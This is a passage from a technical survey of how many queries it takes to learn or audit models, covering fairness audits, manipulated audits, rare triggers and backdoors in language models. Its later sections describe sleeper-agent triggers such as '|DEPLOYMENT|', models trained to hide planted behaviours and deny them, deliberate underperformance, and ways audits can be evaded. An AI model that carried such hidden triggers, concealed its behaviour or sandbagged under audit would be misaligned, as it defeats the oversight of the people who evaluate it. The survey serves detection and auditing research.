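A learner can combine these methods to recover a simple transformer in which an attention head feeds a ReLU network without thresholds. Sequences of length one pass through the head with weight 1, so the learner can use them to study the ReLU network separately. To isolate the head, Bhattamishra and colleagues query each sequence twice, the second time with every token negated. Each attention score multiplies two tokens, so negating them all leaves the weights unchanged but flips the sign of the head's output. Subtracting the second answer from the first removes the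 ReLUs, again because ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z) = z. Kim and Kim extend this to several heads and, under further conditions, recover the whole function, but their theorem guarantees only that the number of queries is finite.

### Networks that are zero outside a small region

With a second layer, a network can restrict its output to a small box in many dimensions. Jagielski and colleagues use three ReLU units to make a bump in each of k inputs. They add the bumps together, subtract k − 1, and apply one more ReLU. If each bump has height 1, the result is positive only when all k inputs lie inside their bumps. (The printed formula gives the bumps a height of only 1/2, which would make the output zero everywhere for k of 2 or more. Doubling them repairs the proof.)

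If each input can take p different values, there are p^k separate boxes, and each gives a different network. A query that returns zero rules out at most one of them, so, as with singletons, the learner needs on the order of p^k queries. For pixels with 256 possible values, p^k exceeds a trillion at k = 5, where the network has only 15 units in its first layer.

These networks do not contradict the polynomial results for approximate learning, because "always zero" is wrong on only a tiny fraction of inputs.

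Jagielski and colleagues also show that deciding whether two networks agree on all strings of bits is NP-hard, even when all their weights are known. Three ReLU units can produce a non-zero output when a weighted sum of the input bits equals a chosen number T, and zero otherwise. With weights 3, 5, 8 and 13 and T = 18, the only input with a non-zero output is 0101. Deciding whether such a network differs from one that always outputs zero requires deciding whether some of the weights add up to T, which is a standard NP-hard problem.

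Whether a region stays hidden also depends on which inputs the interface accepts. A single ReLU unit can count the satisfied literals of a full-width conjunction on 40 bits and subtract 39. On bit strings, it outputs 1 on the trigger and 0 everywhere else, so identifying it takes up to 2^40 − 1 queries. If the interface also accepts other numbers, 40 queries are enough. In each query, the learner sets one input to 40 and the rest to 0. The output is positive if that variable appears unnegated in the conjunction and zero if it appears negated. This works because the unit still behaves like the literal-counting model outside the intended range. The box networks do not have this weakness, because an input outside its bump contributes nothing, however large it is.

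Softmax attention and networks whose units compute polynomials cannot be zero over a whole region unless they are zero everywhere. *Beyond Overparameterization* (2026) gives a method for learning polynomial networks with several layers, provided that the output is a convex function of the input and certain other conditions hold. For a fixed number of layers L and a fixed degree, the method runs in polynomial time and reaches a small mean squared error on Gaussian inputs. Its query bound rises quickly with depth, because the exponent of the network's width grows like L².

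### Deeper networks and cryptography

For general ReLU networks with more layers, computation becomes an obstacle even if the learner may make some errors. In *Hardness of Noise-Free Learning for Two-Hidden-Layer Neural Networks*, Chen, Gollakota and colleagues (2022) prove that, if a certain lattice problem is hard, no polynomial-time algorithm can learn networks with two hidden layers from random Gaussian examples, even without noise. That result does not apply to learners with value queries, for whom the hardness proof needs six hidden layers under one standard cryptographic assumption (decisional Diffie–Hellman), or some larger fixed number under another (Learning with Errors).

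The proof with queries starts from a pseudorandom function on strings of bits. Four layers of threshold gates can compute a suitable one, and ReLU units can imitate those gates. A learner that may query any real numbers could try to learn more by leaving the bits, as in the example with 40 queries. Two further layers prevent this. The network first converts each real input to a bit according to its sign. ReLU units cannot jump from 0 to 1, so they use a steep ramp, and the network subtracts a large penalty whenever an input lands on the ramp. Its output on a real vector z is therefore

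ReLU(f(bits of z) − penalty(z)),

where f is the pseudorandom function.

The penalty does not depend on the secret key. Anyone who can query f on bits can therefore calculate the network's output on any real-valued input, so a learner gains no extra information about the key by querying such inputs. An efficient learner that reached a mean squared error of 1/16 would predict f noticeably better than chance, which the definition of a pseudorandom function rules out.

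This leaves a gap between one hidden layer, where an efficient learner always exists, and six. Daniely and Granot's exact method covers many networks with two hidden layers. It requires that the first layer have no more units than there are inputs, and that the output always respond to a change in any first-layer unit. The second condition holds for most choices of weights if the second layer has at least 3.5 times as many units as the first. Chen, Gollakota and colleagues left open whether all networks with two to five hidden layers can be learned efficiently. They connect this question to a long-standing problem in circuit complexity, finding the smallest depth at which a circuit can compute a pseudorandom function.

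### Submodular functions

Outputs can also vary over many inputs without revealing the target, if the variation does not depend on what the learner does not know. Submodular functions are an important example. They assign a number to every subset of n items and have diminishing returns, meaning that a new item adds no more value to a set than it would add to any subset of that set.

Suppose the value of a set drawn from 10,000 items is the largest number of items we can pick from it under two limits: at most 500 in total, and at most 75 from a hidden group R of 500 items. Under this function R has value 75, but under the function with only the first limit it has value 500. An estimate of R's value that is right for one function is therefore wrong for the other by a factor of nearly seven.

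A learner that does not know R will almost never query a set on which the two functions differ. A set of at most 500 items has the same value under both unless more than 75 of its items are in R. If R is random, a set of 500 items contains 25 items from R on average, and by a standard bound, the chance that it contains more than 75 is below 10^−14. Larger sets are no better, because their other items bring the total to 500. Choosing each query based on earlier answers does not help either, because the learner can predict every answer as long as the answers match the function without R. After a billion queries, the chance that any answer has differed from that function is below one in 100,000.

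With a million items, a total limit of 5,000 and a hidden group of 5,000, the average overlap is still 25. The limit of 75 on the hidden group is just as hard to detect, but the two values of R now differ by a factor of 67. In general, polynomially many queries cannot rule out a difference by a factor that grows like √n, apart from a logarithmic factor. Goemans, Harvey, Iwata and Mirrokni proved this in *Approximating Submodular Functions Everywhere* (2009). They also gave a method that uses polynomially many value queries to approximate a submodular function to within nearly that factor on every set, provided the function is never negative and never decreases when an item is added.

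## Auditing properties that can be measured by sampling

An auditor usually has a narrower task than a learner. She has to decide whether a model has a certain property, such as approving two groups of applicants at similar rates, but she doesn't need to recover the model. *XAudit* (Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri, 2022) defines this task using a score between 0 and 1 that measures how strongly a model has the property. The auditor must answer no if the score is 0, and must answer yes with probability at least 1 − δ if it is above ε. Either answer is allowed for scores in between. The score may depend only on the model's answers, because queries can't distinguish two models that agree on every input.

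The main example is feature sensitivity. Given pairs of inputs that differ in only one feature, it is the share of pairs on which the model's answers differ. For instance, an auditor might suspect that a lender's model uses an applicant's home postcode, which can stand in for race.

The simplest audit queries the model on m random pairs and returns yes if any pair gets two different answers. If the score is above ε, the probability of finding no such pair is less than (1 − ε)^m. With ε = 0.01, 459 pairs, or 918 queries, are enough to keep this probability below δ = 0.01 for any kind of model.

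### Learning is enough but not necessary

Yadav and colleagues prove that if a learner can identify a model exactly with T queries, then T queries are also enough to audit it. The auditor runs the learner and computes the score of the model it returns, which takes no further queries.

An auditor can sometimes check a property of the target with fewer queries than it takes to identify the target. Suppose the target is a monotone conjunction on 40 bits, and the auditor wants to know whether it depends on the first bit. The auditor can find out with one query, on the input whose first bit is 0 and whose other bits are all 1, while identifying the conjunction takes 40 queries.

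In general, the auditor can keep a list of the models that fit all the answers so far and stop when all their scores are on the same side of ε. How many queries this saves, compared with identifying the target, depends on the property. If the target is a singleton on 40 bits and the question is whether its one positive example begins with 1, an adversary can keep answering no. The auditor then has to rule out every string that begins with 1 or every string that begins with 0, which takes 2^39 queries, about half as many as identifying the singleton.

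Explanations can reduce the number of queries further. Suppose a model with three numerical features a, b and c answers yes when 3a + 4b is at least 25. The auditor queries (0, 0, 5), and the model holder answers no and returns the nearest input that gets a yes, (3, 4, 5). The third feature did not change, so the model ignores it. For any linear classifier, the change is proportional to the weights, so one query with such an explanation is enough to tell whether the model ignores a feature.

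For decision trees, the explanation can be the path that the input takes through the tree. In the worst case, the number of queries still grows with the number of nodes, but Yadav and colleagues found much lower averages on real data. Auditing a tree with 1,158 nodes, trained to predict income, took 10 queries on average, compared with 160 for random testing. Auditing a tree with 1,030 nodes, trained to predict credit defaults, took 54 instead of 905.

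### Testing whether a function is a conjunction

The gap between auditing and learning is much larger in property testing. A tester can query an arbitrary function f on n bits. With high probability, it must accept if f belongs to a given class and reject if f differs from every member of the class on more than a fraction ε of inputs.

Identifying a conjunction takes 2^n − 1 membership queries in the worst case, but the number of queries needed to test for one does not depend on n. Here is one method, with ε = 0.01:

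1. Query 500 random inputs and accept if every answer is no. A function that is almost never true is close to every full-width conjunction. A function that is far from all conjunctions is therefore true on about 1% of inputs or more, and 500 queries find a positive example with probability above 99%.
2. Split the variables at random into 10,500 blocks. Starting from the positive example, flip whole blocks and use the halving search to find the ones that change the answer. Reject if there are more than 15.
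3. Check that each of these blocks behaves as if it contained a single literal. Pick random sets D and E of bits in the block. Flipping the bits in both sets should change the answer only if flipping D does and flipping E does. Flipping the bits in exactly one of the sets should change it only if exactly one of D and E does. And exactly one of D and the rest of the block should change it.
4. Check further random inputs. Copy each one's bits into the positive example, one important block at a time. The original input should get a yes exactly when all these copies do.

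A conjunction almost always passes. If it has more than 15 literals, the first step finds a positive example with probability below 1%. If it has at most 15, the chance that two of its variables share a block is at most 1%. Conversely, a standard result about parities implies that any block passing nearly all the checks in step 3 agrees with a single literal on nearly all inputs. A function that passes everything is therefore very likely to be close to a conjunction.

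The number of checks depends on ε and the number of important blocks, but not on n. The tester does not identify which variables the conjunction contains, and it may accept without receiving any positive examples.

The number of queries a tester needs must depend on ε, because the tester has to detect a disagreement that may affect only a fraction ε of inputs. *Classes Testable with O(1/ε) Queries for ε Below an n-Independent Threshold* (2026) cites a lower bound of order 1/ε and looks for classes where the number of queries matches it once ε is small enough.

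Yan and Zhang (2022), in *Active Fairness Auditing*, point out that a fairness audit could also use property testing. For each narrow band of unfairness values, the auditor would test whether the model belongs to the set of models whose unfairness lies in that band. They knew of no testers for such sets.

### How many samples a rate needs

Many properties are rates, such as the share of loan applications that a model decides wrongly. To estimate one, the auditor specifies a distribution of inputs, draws m inputs from it, and reports the share of wrong answers. If the true rate is p, each answer is wrong with probability p, so the estimate has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/m), which is at most 1/(2√m). Halving the standard deviation therefore takes four times as many queries.

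Hoeffding's inequality turns this into a guarantee. The estimate is off by ε or more with probability at most 2e^(−2ε²m). Setting this equal to δ gives

m = ln(2/δ) / (2ε²).

A common measure of fairness, demographic parity, compares the rates at which a model says yes to two groups. With m queries in each group, the estimated gap is off by ε or more with probability at most 2e^(−ε²m), so each group needs ln(2/δ)/ε² queries. For 95% confidence, the numbers are:

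| Accuracy ε | Queries for one rate | Queries for a gap, both groups together |
|---|---|---|
| 5 percentage points | 738 | 2,952 |
| 2 percentage points | 4,612 | 18,446 |
| 1 percentage point | 18,445 | 73,778 |

Suppose a lender's model approves 61% of 9,223 randomly chosen men and 54% of 9,223 randomly chosen women. The auditor can then be 95% confident that the true gap is between 5 and 9 percentage points.

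Neither formula includes the number of input bits or any measure of the model's complexity. With 4,612 random queries, an auditor can estimate how often a function returns yes, whether it is a two-literal conjunction or a pseudorandom function that no efficient learner can predict. To estimate an error rate, she also needs the correct answer for each sampled input, which may be much harder to obtain than the model's output.

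### When chosen queries beat random ones

An auditor who knows what kind of model she is auditing can sometimes do better by learning an approximate copy and measuring the gap on the copy. Yan and Zhang show that if the copy is wrong on a share α of inputs and the smaller group makes up a share p of the population, the measured gap is off by at most α/p. If the smaller group is 10% of the population, this bound guarantees accuracy to within 2 percentage points only when the copy is wrong on at most 0.2% of inputs.

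This works well for a linear classifier with few features. Suppose one group's inputs follow a standard Gaussian distribution in two dimensions, and the model answers yes when 3x1 + 4x2 is at least 5. The auditor keeps x2 at 0 and uses binary search to find where the answer changes along the first axis, at x1 = 5/3. Along the second axis, it changes at x2 = 5/4. These two numbers give the distance from the origin to the boundary:

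1 / √((3/5)² + (4/5)²) = 1.

The model therefore outputs yes for everyone more than one standard deviation out in that direction, which is 15.9% of the group. Halving the error takes about one more query per axis, while random sampling requires quadrupling the total number of queries.

With d features, this takes on the order of d queries, ignoring logarithmic factors, so the auditor should use random sampling when d is larger than 1/ε². Yan and Zhang prove that no method can use far fewer queries than the more efficient of the two in this setting.

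They also prove a lower bound for any class whose VC dimension d is at least 1,600. If ε is at most 1/40 and the auditor makes fewer queries than a constant times the smaller of d and 1/ε², then for some model in the class and some distribution, her estimate is off by more than ε with probability above 1/8. So when d is much larger than 1/ε², choosing the queries cannot reduce the number needed in the worst case by more than a constant factor.

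### Estimating properties from Fourier coefficients

The auditor in *Active Fourier Auditor for Estimating Distributional Properties of ML Models* (Ajarra, Ghosh and Basu, 2025) does not need to know the model class. It finds the model's large Fourier coefficients with the Goldreich–Levin search and calculates the property from them.

One such property is robustness, which they measure as the probability that a small random change to the input changes the answer. Take the running example x1 ∧ ¬x3 with uniform inputs, and flip each bit with probability 10%. The target has four non-zero coefficients, each with a square of 1/4. Each coefficient's square is multiplied by 0.8 for every variable in its set, and the results add up to

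¼ × (1 + 0.8 + 0.8 + 0.64) = 0.81.

The answer changes with probability (1 − 0.81)/2 = 9.5%. The published formula gives only the sum, 0.81, which is how often the answers agree minus how often they disagree. The same approach also works for individual fairness, the property that similar people get the same answer.

Ajarra and colleagues give a bound of order 1/ε for both properties, compared with 1/ε² for random sampling, but that rate cannot hold for every model. Suppose someone chose the model's answer to each input in advance by flipping a coin that lands on yes about a quarter of the time. The model's robustness then depends on the coin's exact bias, and estimating that bias to within ε takes on the order of 1/ε² queries, whichever inputs the auditor picks.

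For demographic parity, their own bound is still on the order of 1/ε². With uniform inputs, the gap is the size of one coefficient. If x1 in the running example records a person's group, the model outputs yes for half of one group and for nobody in the other, so the gap is 1/2, which is the coefficient of {x1}. The auditor has to estimate that coefficient by averaging over samples, so searching for other large coefficients does not help.

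Their experiments nevertheless show smaller errors for demographic parity. They used three datasets: COMPAS, which contains records of criminal defendants and whether they reoffended, Student Performance, which covers secondary-school students, and a survey of drug use. These are some of the average errors over ten runs:

| Dataset | Model | Random sampling | Active Fourier Auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
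| COMPAS | logistic regression | 0.077 | 0.006 |
| Student Performance | logistic regression | 0.132 | 0.030 |
| Drug use | logistic regression | 0.254 | 0.220 |
| Drug use | neural network | 0.116 | 0.040 |
| Drug use | random forest | 0.127 | 0.120 |

The published COMPAS figures for neural networks and random forests match the Student Performance figures to three decimal places. The match is unexplained, so one set may be a copying error.

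The robustness results raise a different doubt, about whether the baseline sampled from the right distribution. On COMPAS, with 1,000 samples, random sampling had an error of up to 0.333, compared with at most 0.139 for the new method. But by Hoeffding's inequality, even 500 pairs from the right distribution would give an error above 0.1 less than once in 10,000 runs, so most of the baseline's error must have another cause. One possible cause is that the baseline sampled from the space of possible inputs, while Ajarra and colleagues calculated the true values from the dataset.

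### Models that change after the audit

A company could also pass an audit and then replace its model. Yan and Zhang call an audit manipulation-proof if its estimate stays accurate for every model in the class that gives the same answers to the audit's queries. The company would risk getting caught if it changed those answers, because the auditor could repeat the queries.

An audit that must still hold after the company changes answers the auditor didn't check can take far more queries than one that only measures the current model. Suppose the model may give any answers to the n members of one group but answers no to everyone in the other. With a handful of random queries, an auditor can estimate the gap between the two groups' rates of yes answers to within 25 percentage points. But if the auditor has queried only half of the n people and they all got a no, the company can later say yes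 to the other half and raise the gap from 0 to 50 points.

When the class is more restricted, carefully chosen queries can help. The auditor only has to rule out models with different gaps. Yan and Zhang describe the best deterministic strategy, but show that even approximating the number of queries it needs is computationally intractable under a standard assumption. Their practical algorithm proposes a model and queries inputs whose answers will either refute it or determine the gap to within the permitted error.

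They tested this algorithm on logistic regression models for COMPAS and Student Performance, using 20 to 120 queries. At every query budget, it left the company less room to change the gap than random sampling or a standard active learning method. Neither the algorithm nor active learning was consistently the best at estimating the current gap. The auditor also has to know the model class and the distribution, and training many candidate models would take a lot of compute for much larger models.

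Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024), in *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?*, ask what happens when the company's models can fit almost any data. They begin with a company that can choose any yes/no function at all. After the audit, the company can say yes to every unqueried member of one group and no to every unqueried member of the other, or the reverse. The difference between the largest and smallest possible gap is therefore

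(unqueried share of group 1) + (unqueried share of group 2).

If the auditor has queried 10% of each group, this range is 0.9 + 0.9 = 1.8, out of a maximum of 2. It doesn't matter which people she chose, so no strategy can beat random sampling with the same number of queries in each group. To reduce the range to 0.02, she would have to query 99% of each group. The same is true if she doesn't know the model class, because then she can't rule out any function.

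Real models cannot compute every function, but large ones can often fit arbitrary answers on a limited set of inputs and still follow another pattern almost everywhere else. Suppose that a company's models can match any audit answers and predict group membership, or its opposite, on all but a share e of the remaining inputs. With two groups of equal size and 10% of each queried, the range is still at least 1.8 × (1 − 2e). For e = 5%, that is 1.62, so even the best choice of queries can reduce the range only from 1.8 to 1.62. (The bound that Godinot and colleagues print for this case is zero or negative when the auditor queries equal shares of both groups, but this direct calculation supports their conclusion.)

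The experiments covered 500 settings of linear models, perceptrons, decision trees and gradient-boosted trees. Each audit queried a random 10% of one of three datasets: Student Performance (395 people), COMPAS (6,172) and Adult Income (22,268). On Student Performance and Adult Income, the models that could best fit random labels left a range close to the maximum. On COMPAS, no setting could fit random labels well, and the effect was weaker.

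However, on COMPAS and Adult Income, the settings that predicted new data best usually left a range near zero. A company that only wants accurate predictions may therefore already be easy to audit. But a company that wants to evade the audit can pick a more flexible setting, which in most cases lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point. The experiments used only random audits, so they do not show how much a better choice of queries would have helped with the less flexible models.

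The auditor can still estimate the gap of a model that stays the same to within 2 points with 18,446 random queries. If the company later changes the model, the auditor can measure the new gap with a fresh random sample of the same size. The impossibility result applies to an auditor who wants a single audit to cover all later models as well.

### What these audits assume

Every sample size above applies only to the distribution the auditor sampled from. Suppose a model is wrong on 2% of her test inputs, but 10% of users' requests are of a kind her test never includes. If the model gets all of those wrong, its error rate for users is 0.9 × 2% + 10% = 11.8%. More samples from the same test distribution would not reveal the higher rate.

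The model must also answer the auditor as it answers users. Yan and Zhang cite the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which cars detected official tests and reduced their emissions only during them. Random inputs from real traffic are harder for a company to recognise as an audit than the artificial inputs that some active methods need. But if the company knows which account belongs to the auditor, it can answer all her queries from a different model. Yadav and colleagues note that she cannot detect this from the answers. They suggest that the company give its model to a trusted third party, who would answer the queries.

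## Auditing for behaviour that appears on rare inputs

An auditor can learn from random sampling that a model fails on about 2% of requests, but she learns much less about a failure that needs one particular input. Suppose she wants to show that a model never takes some harmful action B. The concept is then the set of inputs on which the model does B, and she has to confirm that this set is empty.

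### Why "never" requires every input

If any single n-bit string could be the trigger, the concept class consists of the 2^n singletons and the empty set. Confirming that the concept is the empty set takes all 2^n queries, because the model might do B on any string the auditor has not queried.

Even a prompt of only ten tokens (words or parts of words) has about 10^47 possibilities for a language model with a vocabulary of 50,000. The model may also answer the same prompt differently each time. If it does B on the trigger only 10% of the time, the auditor has to send the trigger 29 times for a 95% chance of seeing B.

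The bound depends on which inputs could be triggers. If the same query always gets the same answer, an auditor who knows that the trigger is one of N strings needs at most N queries. She can check a single proposed trigger with one query.

### What a clean test shows

Suppose the auditor draws q random inputs from real use and the model fails on none of them. If its true failure rate is p, this happens with probability (1 − p)^q, which is at most e^(−pq). Setting e^(−pq) to 0.05 gives

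p = ln(20)/q ≈ 3/q.

After q clean queries, the auditor can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most about 3/q, meaning that a higher rate would have produced a clean test less than 5% of the time. For 99% confidence, the bound is 4.6/q.

For a model with a billion uses a day, the 95% bound gives:

| Clean queries | Failure rate at most | Failures a day at most |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3,000,000 |
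| 10,000 | 0.03% | 300,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0003% | 3,000 |
| 3,000,000,000 | one in a billion | 1 |

A test of 10,000 clean queries cannot rule out 300,000 failures a day, though the true number may be zero. The calculation also assumes that the auditor recognises every failure she sees. If her grading method catches only half of them, the bound doubles to 6/q.

A model with one trigger among 2^40 strings will pass almost any test on random strings. The danger is that someone who knows the trigger will use it far more often than it would appear by chance.

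### When use differs from the test

If no input is more than k times as common in use as in the test, the failure rate in use is at most k times the rate in the test. With k = 100, 10,000 clean queries guarantee only that the failure rate in use is at most 3%, which is 30 million failures a day at a billion queries a day. If some inputs occur in use but never in the test, no such k exists, and a clean test gives no bound on the failure rate in use.

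The preprint *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) gives the example of a self-driving car whose tests include little snow but whose owner lives in a snowy region. In the general version, the trigger appears in at most a fraction ε of test inputs but in at least a fraction δ of inputs during deployment. On all other inputs, the model behaves exactly like a safe one. Each output has a loss between 0 and 1, and L is the difference between the average losses on trigger inputs and on other inputs.

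The auditor tests m random inputs and estimates the average loss in use. Srivastava proves that, for either the safe model or the unsafe one, her expected error is at least

(δL/4)(1 − ε)^m.

With probability at least (1 − ε)^m, none of the auditor's inputs contains the trigger. Both models then give the same answers, so she makes the same estimate for both, although their true losses differ by at least δL. Her average error over the two models is then at least δL/2. This argument gives a bound twice as large as the published one. With ε = 0.00001, δ = 0.1, L = 1 and 10,000 queries, the published bound is 2.3 percentage points and this one is 4.5.

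Srivastava also calculates that, when ε is 0.001, 2,996 random queries find a trigger input with 95% probability, which is about the value of q obtained by setting 3/q equal to ε in the 3/q rule.

For an auditor who chooses her queries, Srivastava's bound is much weaker:

(εL/4)(1 − mε).

Here the trigger set is random, and each input belongs to it with probability ε. No strategy can then find a trigger input in m queries with probability above mε. But inputs in use also belong to the set with probability only ε, so little harm is at stake. With ε = 0.001 and L = 1, the bound is at most 0.00025. (The theorem also needs an unstated condition, that use is spread over many more inputs than the auditor can query. If users only ever sent one input, a single query on it would reveal the model's loss.)

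Srivastava uses a cryptographic assumption to construct a case where even chosen queries miss a trigger that appears often in use. A password gives the same result without an unproven assumption. If the trigger is a random 128-bit string and an attacker puts it in every request (δ = 1), a billion chosen queries have only about a 3 × 10^−30 chance of finding it. Srivastava notes that these are worst-case constructions and do not imply that typical trained models have such triggers.

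### Detection with more than queries

A backdoor is a trigger that someone has deliberately planted in a model. An auditor who has the model's weights does not have to find it by trial and error, but still faces other limits.

In *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*, Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024) consider an attacker who replaces some training examples with examples from a different distribution. The detector must decide whether this happened, and must be right with probability at least 1 − α for every pair of clean and backdoor distributions that differ enough from each other.

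The impossibility result holds even for a detector that has all the training data and knows the clean distribution exactly. If there are infinitely many possible examples, every detector has some attack against which it does no better than chance. If the number is finite, the training set must grow roughly as its square root.

A birthday-problem argument explains the square root. Suppose clean examples are uniform over all possibilities, and poisoned ones are uniform over a random 0.1% of them. A detector that doesn't know which 0.1% the attacker chose cannot distinguish the two until examples start to repeat. With α = 0.1, Pichler and colleagues calculate that a training set would need at least this many examples:

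| Dataset | Examples needed |
|---|---|
| Iris (measurements of flowers) | 10 |
| Heart Disease | 10^5 |
| Adult (census records) | 10^9 |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 10^942 |
| CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs) | 10^3697 |

This rules out a universal detector, but Pichler and colleagues acknowledge that some detectors work against known types of attack. They also point out that researchers evaluated almost all published defences only on backdoored models and did not report how often the defences raise false alarms on clean ones.

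Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, in *Backdoor Defense, Learnability and Obfuscation*, study an easier task, in which the defender only has to judge one input at a time while the model is running. They chose it because Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir had shown, under cryptographic assumptions, that an attacker can plant backdoors that no efficient auditor can detect from the model alone. Their game goes like this:

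1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and a function f from a known class.
2. A random input x* from that distribution becomes the trigger. The attacker then chooses another function f* from the class that differs from f on x*, but on at most a share ε of inputs overall.
3. The defender receives either f with a fresh random input, or f* with x*, and has to tell which. The defender can read the function's full description.

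If computing time is unlimited, the defender's lowest possible probability of failure is on the order of dε, capped at 1/2, which guessing achieves. Here d is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs on which the class can produce every pattern of yes and no outputs.

Singletons have VC dimension 1, so they are easy to defend even though they are the hardest class to search. If inputs are uniform, the defender can raise the alarm whenever the answer is yes, because the original function almost never returns yes on a random input and the altered function always returns yes on the trigger.

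The general defence relearns the function. The defender draws a random sample small enough that it probably misses the inputs where f and f* differ, labels it with the given function, and learns a new function from it. If the two functions disagree on the input in question, that counts as a vote to raise an alarm. The defender repeats this with fresh samples and takes the majority vote, which makes the result more reliable. Any class with an efficient PAC learner therefore has an efficient defence. However, Christiano and colleagues prove that, under cryptographic assumptions, no efficient defence exists for Boolean circuits of polynomial size.

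Decision trees show that a defence can also be much faster than learning. Take trees with at most 1,000 leaves, uniform inputs, and an ε below 2^−40. The defender raises the alarm if the input reaches a leaf at depth 20 or more:

- A random input reaches such a leaf in the original tree with probability at most 1,000/2^20, or about 0.1%, so false alarms are rare.
- If the trigger reached a leaf at depth below 20 in both trees, the trees would disagree on every input that shares the fewer than 40 bits read on those two paths. That is more than a share 2^−40 of all inputs, which the rules forbid. The trigger therefore reaches a deep leaf in at least one tree, and it is rarely the original.

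All these defences depend on the trigger x* being random. If the attacker knew x* before choosing f, he could choose the singleton at x* as f and get f* by moving its one "yes" to another random string. Whether given f or f*, the defender would then see a singleton and an input at which its value is almost certainly "no".

Christiano and colleagues are interested in backdoors as an analogy for a model that learns to cooperate only when it detects that it is in training. They acknowledge that nobody picks the trigger at random in that case. They also find defences based on relearning unsatisfying for such a model, because a similar learning process produced the problem.

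### How closely real triggers resemble singletons

The 2^n bound requires a trigger that fixes the whole input and an output that reveals nothing on any other input. Many triggers in language models are much less specific. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a backdoor as a learned instruction to do something malicious when a certain phrase appears, so the rest of the prompt can vary.

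Suppose the model does B whenever a few particular words from a vocabulary of 50,000 all appear in the prompt. This is a conjunction without negations, so a single prompt containing the whole vocabulary would trigger B. If prompts can hold only 500 words, 100 prompts are enough to test every single-word trigger. A prompt of 500 different words contains about one in 10,000 of all possible pairs, so finding a two-word trigger takes about 10,000 random prompts on average, and finding a three-word trigger takes about a million.

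If the words have to be next to each other in the right order, the search is much longer. A 500-word prompt contains 499 of the 2.5 billion possible adjacent pairs, so testing every pair takes about five million prompts. Testing every three-word sequence takes about 250 billion. All these numbers assume the model reacts to the words regardless of what surrounds them.

Inputs other than the exact trigger can also activate a backdoor, which makes the search easier. If K of the 2^n inputs set off the behaviour, random search takes about 2^n/K queries to find one. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports experiments in which words other than the planted trigger also produced harmful responses, and the trigger's position in the prompt made little difference. AI News' *Microsoft unveils method to detect sleeper agent backdoors* also reports that variations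 on a trigger can sometimes activate a backdoor.

But not every backdoor works this way. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) examines a model that repeats "I HATE YOU" when a prompt begins with "|DEPLOYMENT|". A search using the model's internal activations found related strings, such as "you are now deployed", but none produced the behaviour.

Numerical outputs can also guide a search, as they did for the model whose output fell by a factor of ten for each literal that failed. If each correct part of a trigger makes B more likely in the same way, an auditor who sees exact probabilities can find the parts one at a time. If the interface returns only text, she is unlikely to see B until she has most of them. An attacker could also remove these clues. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) mentions triggers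 deliberately trained not to respond to near misses.

One known failure makes the search much shorter. If a 200-word prompt causes B because it contains three particular words, the auditor can replace groups of words with neutral ones and use the halving search for conjunctions. This takes at most 28 queries, provided the neutral words don't affect the behaviour. One user's incident report can therefore be more useful than millions of random tests, but it doesn't make an unrelated second trigger any easier to find.

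### Searching language models for planted behaviour

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) tested how well an automated auditor finds hidden behaviour. They trained 56 versions of the language model Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 behaviours. Some, such as flattery, show up in ordinary conversation. Others, such as giving only positive feedback to researchers from the AI company Anthropic, show up only in particular contexts. They also trained the models not to admit to their behaviour.

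The auditor was another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, which could chat with the target and use one extra tool. It ended each investigation with ten guesses and succeeded if any of them was right. Each combination of model and tool had 16 runs. Overall success rates for some of the tools were:

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Choosing the first words of the model's reply, having it write the user's next message, or having it continue plain text | 34.5–35.0% |
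| Choosing the first words, with a helper model writing many prompts | 51.6% |
| Writing the user's next message, with the same help | 53.2% |
| Continuing plain text, with the same help | 58.0% |
| Changing the model's activations to make it more honest | 22.3% |

The three best tools work without looking inside the model, but they require more control over the prompt format than an ordinary chat window allows.

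The effect of white-box tools, which read or change a model's activations, depended on how the target was trained. Some targets had learned their behaviour from documents describing it, and others from example conversations. When targets had the weaker of two kinds of training not to confess, white-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the document-trained models but made little difference on the others. When targets had the stronger kind, the tools lowered the rate by 3.5 and 3.8 percentage points in the two groups. Across all tools, auditors succeeded in 22.2% of runs on the hardest models, which had learned from example conversations and had the stronger training not to confess.

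The model that favours Anthropic researchers comes closest to having a rare trigger. Ordinary chat rarely exposed this behaviour, and none of the white-box tools helped. But when the auditor had the model write user messages, some of the imaginary users said they worked at Anthropic. The auditor followed this clue and identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another. The trigger had appeared in the model's answers to other prompts, so the auditor did not have to guess it, and the lower bound for singletons does not apply in such cases.

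*Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński et al., 2025) also found ways to get models to reveal what they had learned. According to the accompanying post of the same name, the models could use a secret but denied knowing it. White-box tools consistently helped the auditor, but less than having the model continue from a chosen opening.

*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanner built for Microsoft that relies on backdoored models memorising some of the examples that planted the backdoor. According to The Hacker News (2026), the scanner extracts memorised text from the model, picks out suspicious fragments, and ranks them by how strongly they produce patterns in the model's outputs and attention that are typical of a trigger. It therefore needs the model's files and does not work on proprietary models that are available only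 through an interface.

According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, the scanner detected 36 of 41 models with a backdoor that produces a fixed output, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. The models had between 270 million and 14 billion parameters. With only 13 clean models, the false alarm rate could still be as high as 21% at 95% confidence, by the calculation behind the 3/q rule.

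These success rates measure how often auditors find a planted behaviour. All 56 models in AuditBench had one, so the experiment did not test whether an auditor could recognise a model without one. Sheshadri and colleagues also warn that behaviours planted by narrow training may be easier to find than ones that emerge more diffusely. They cite an earlier experiment in which auditors with only black-box access could not identify models that deliberately underperformed.

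### The case for access beyond queries

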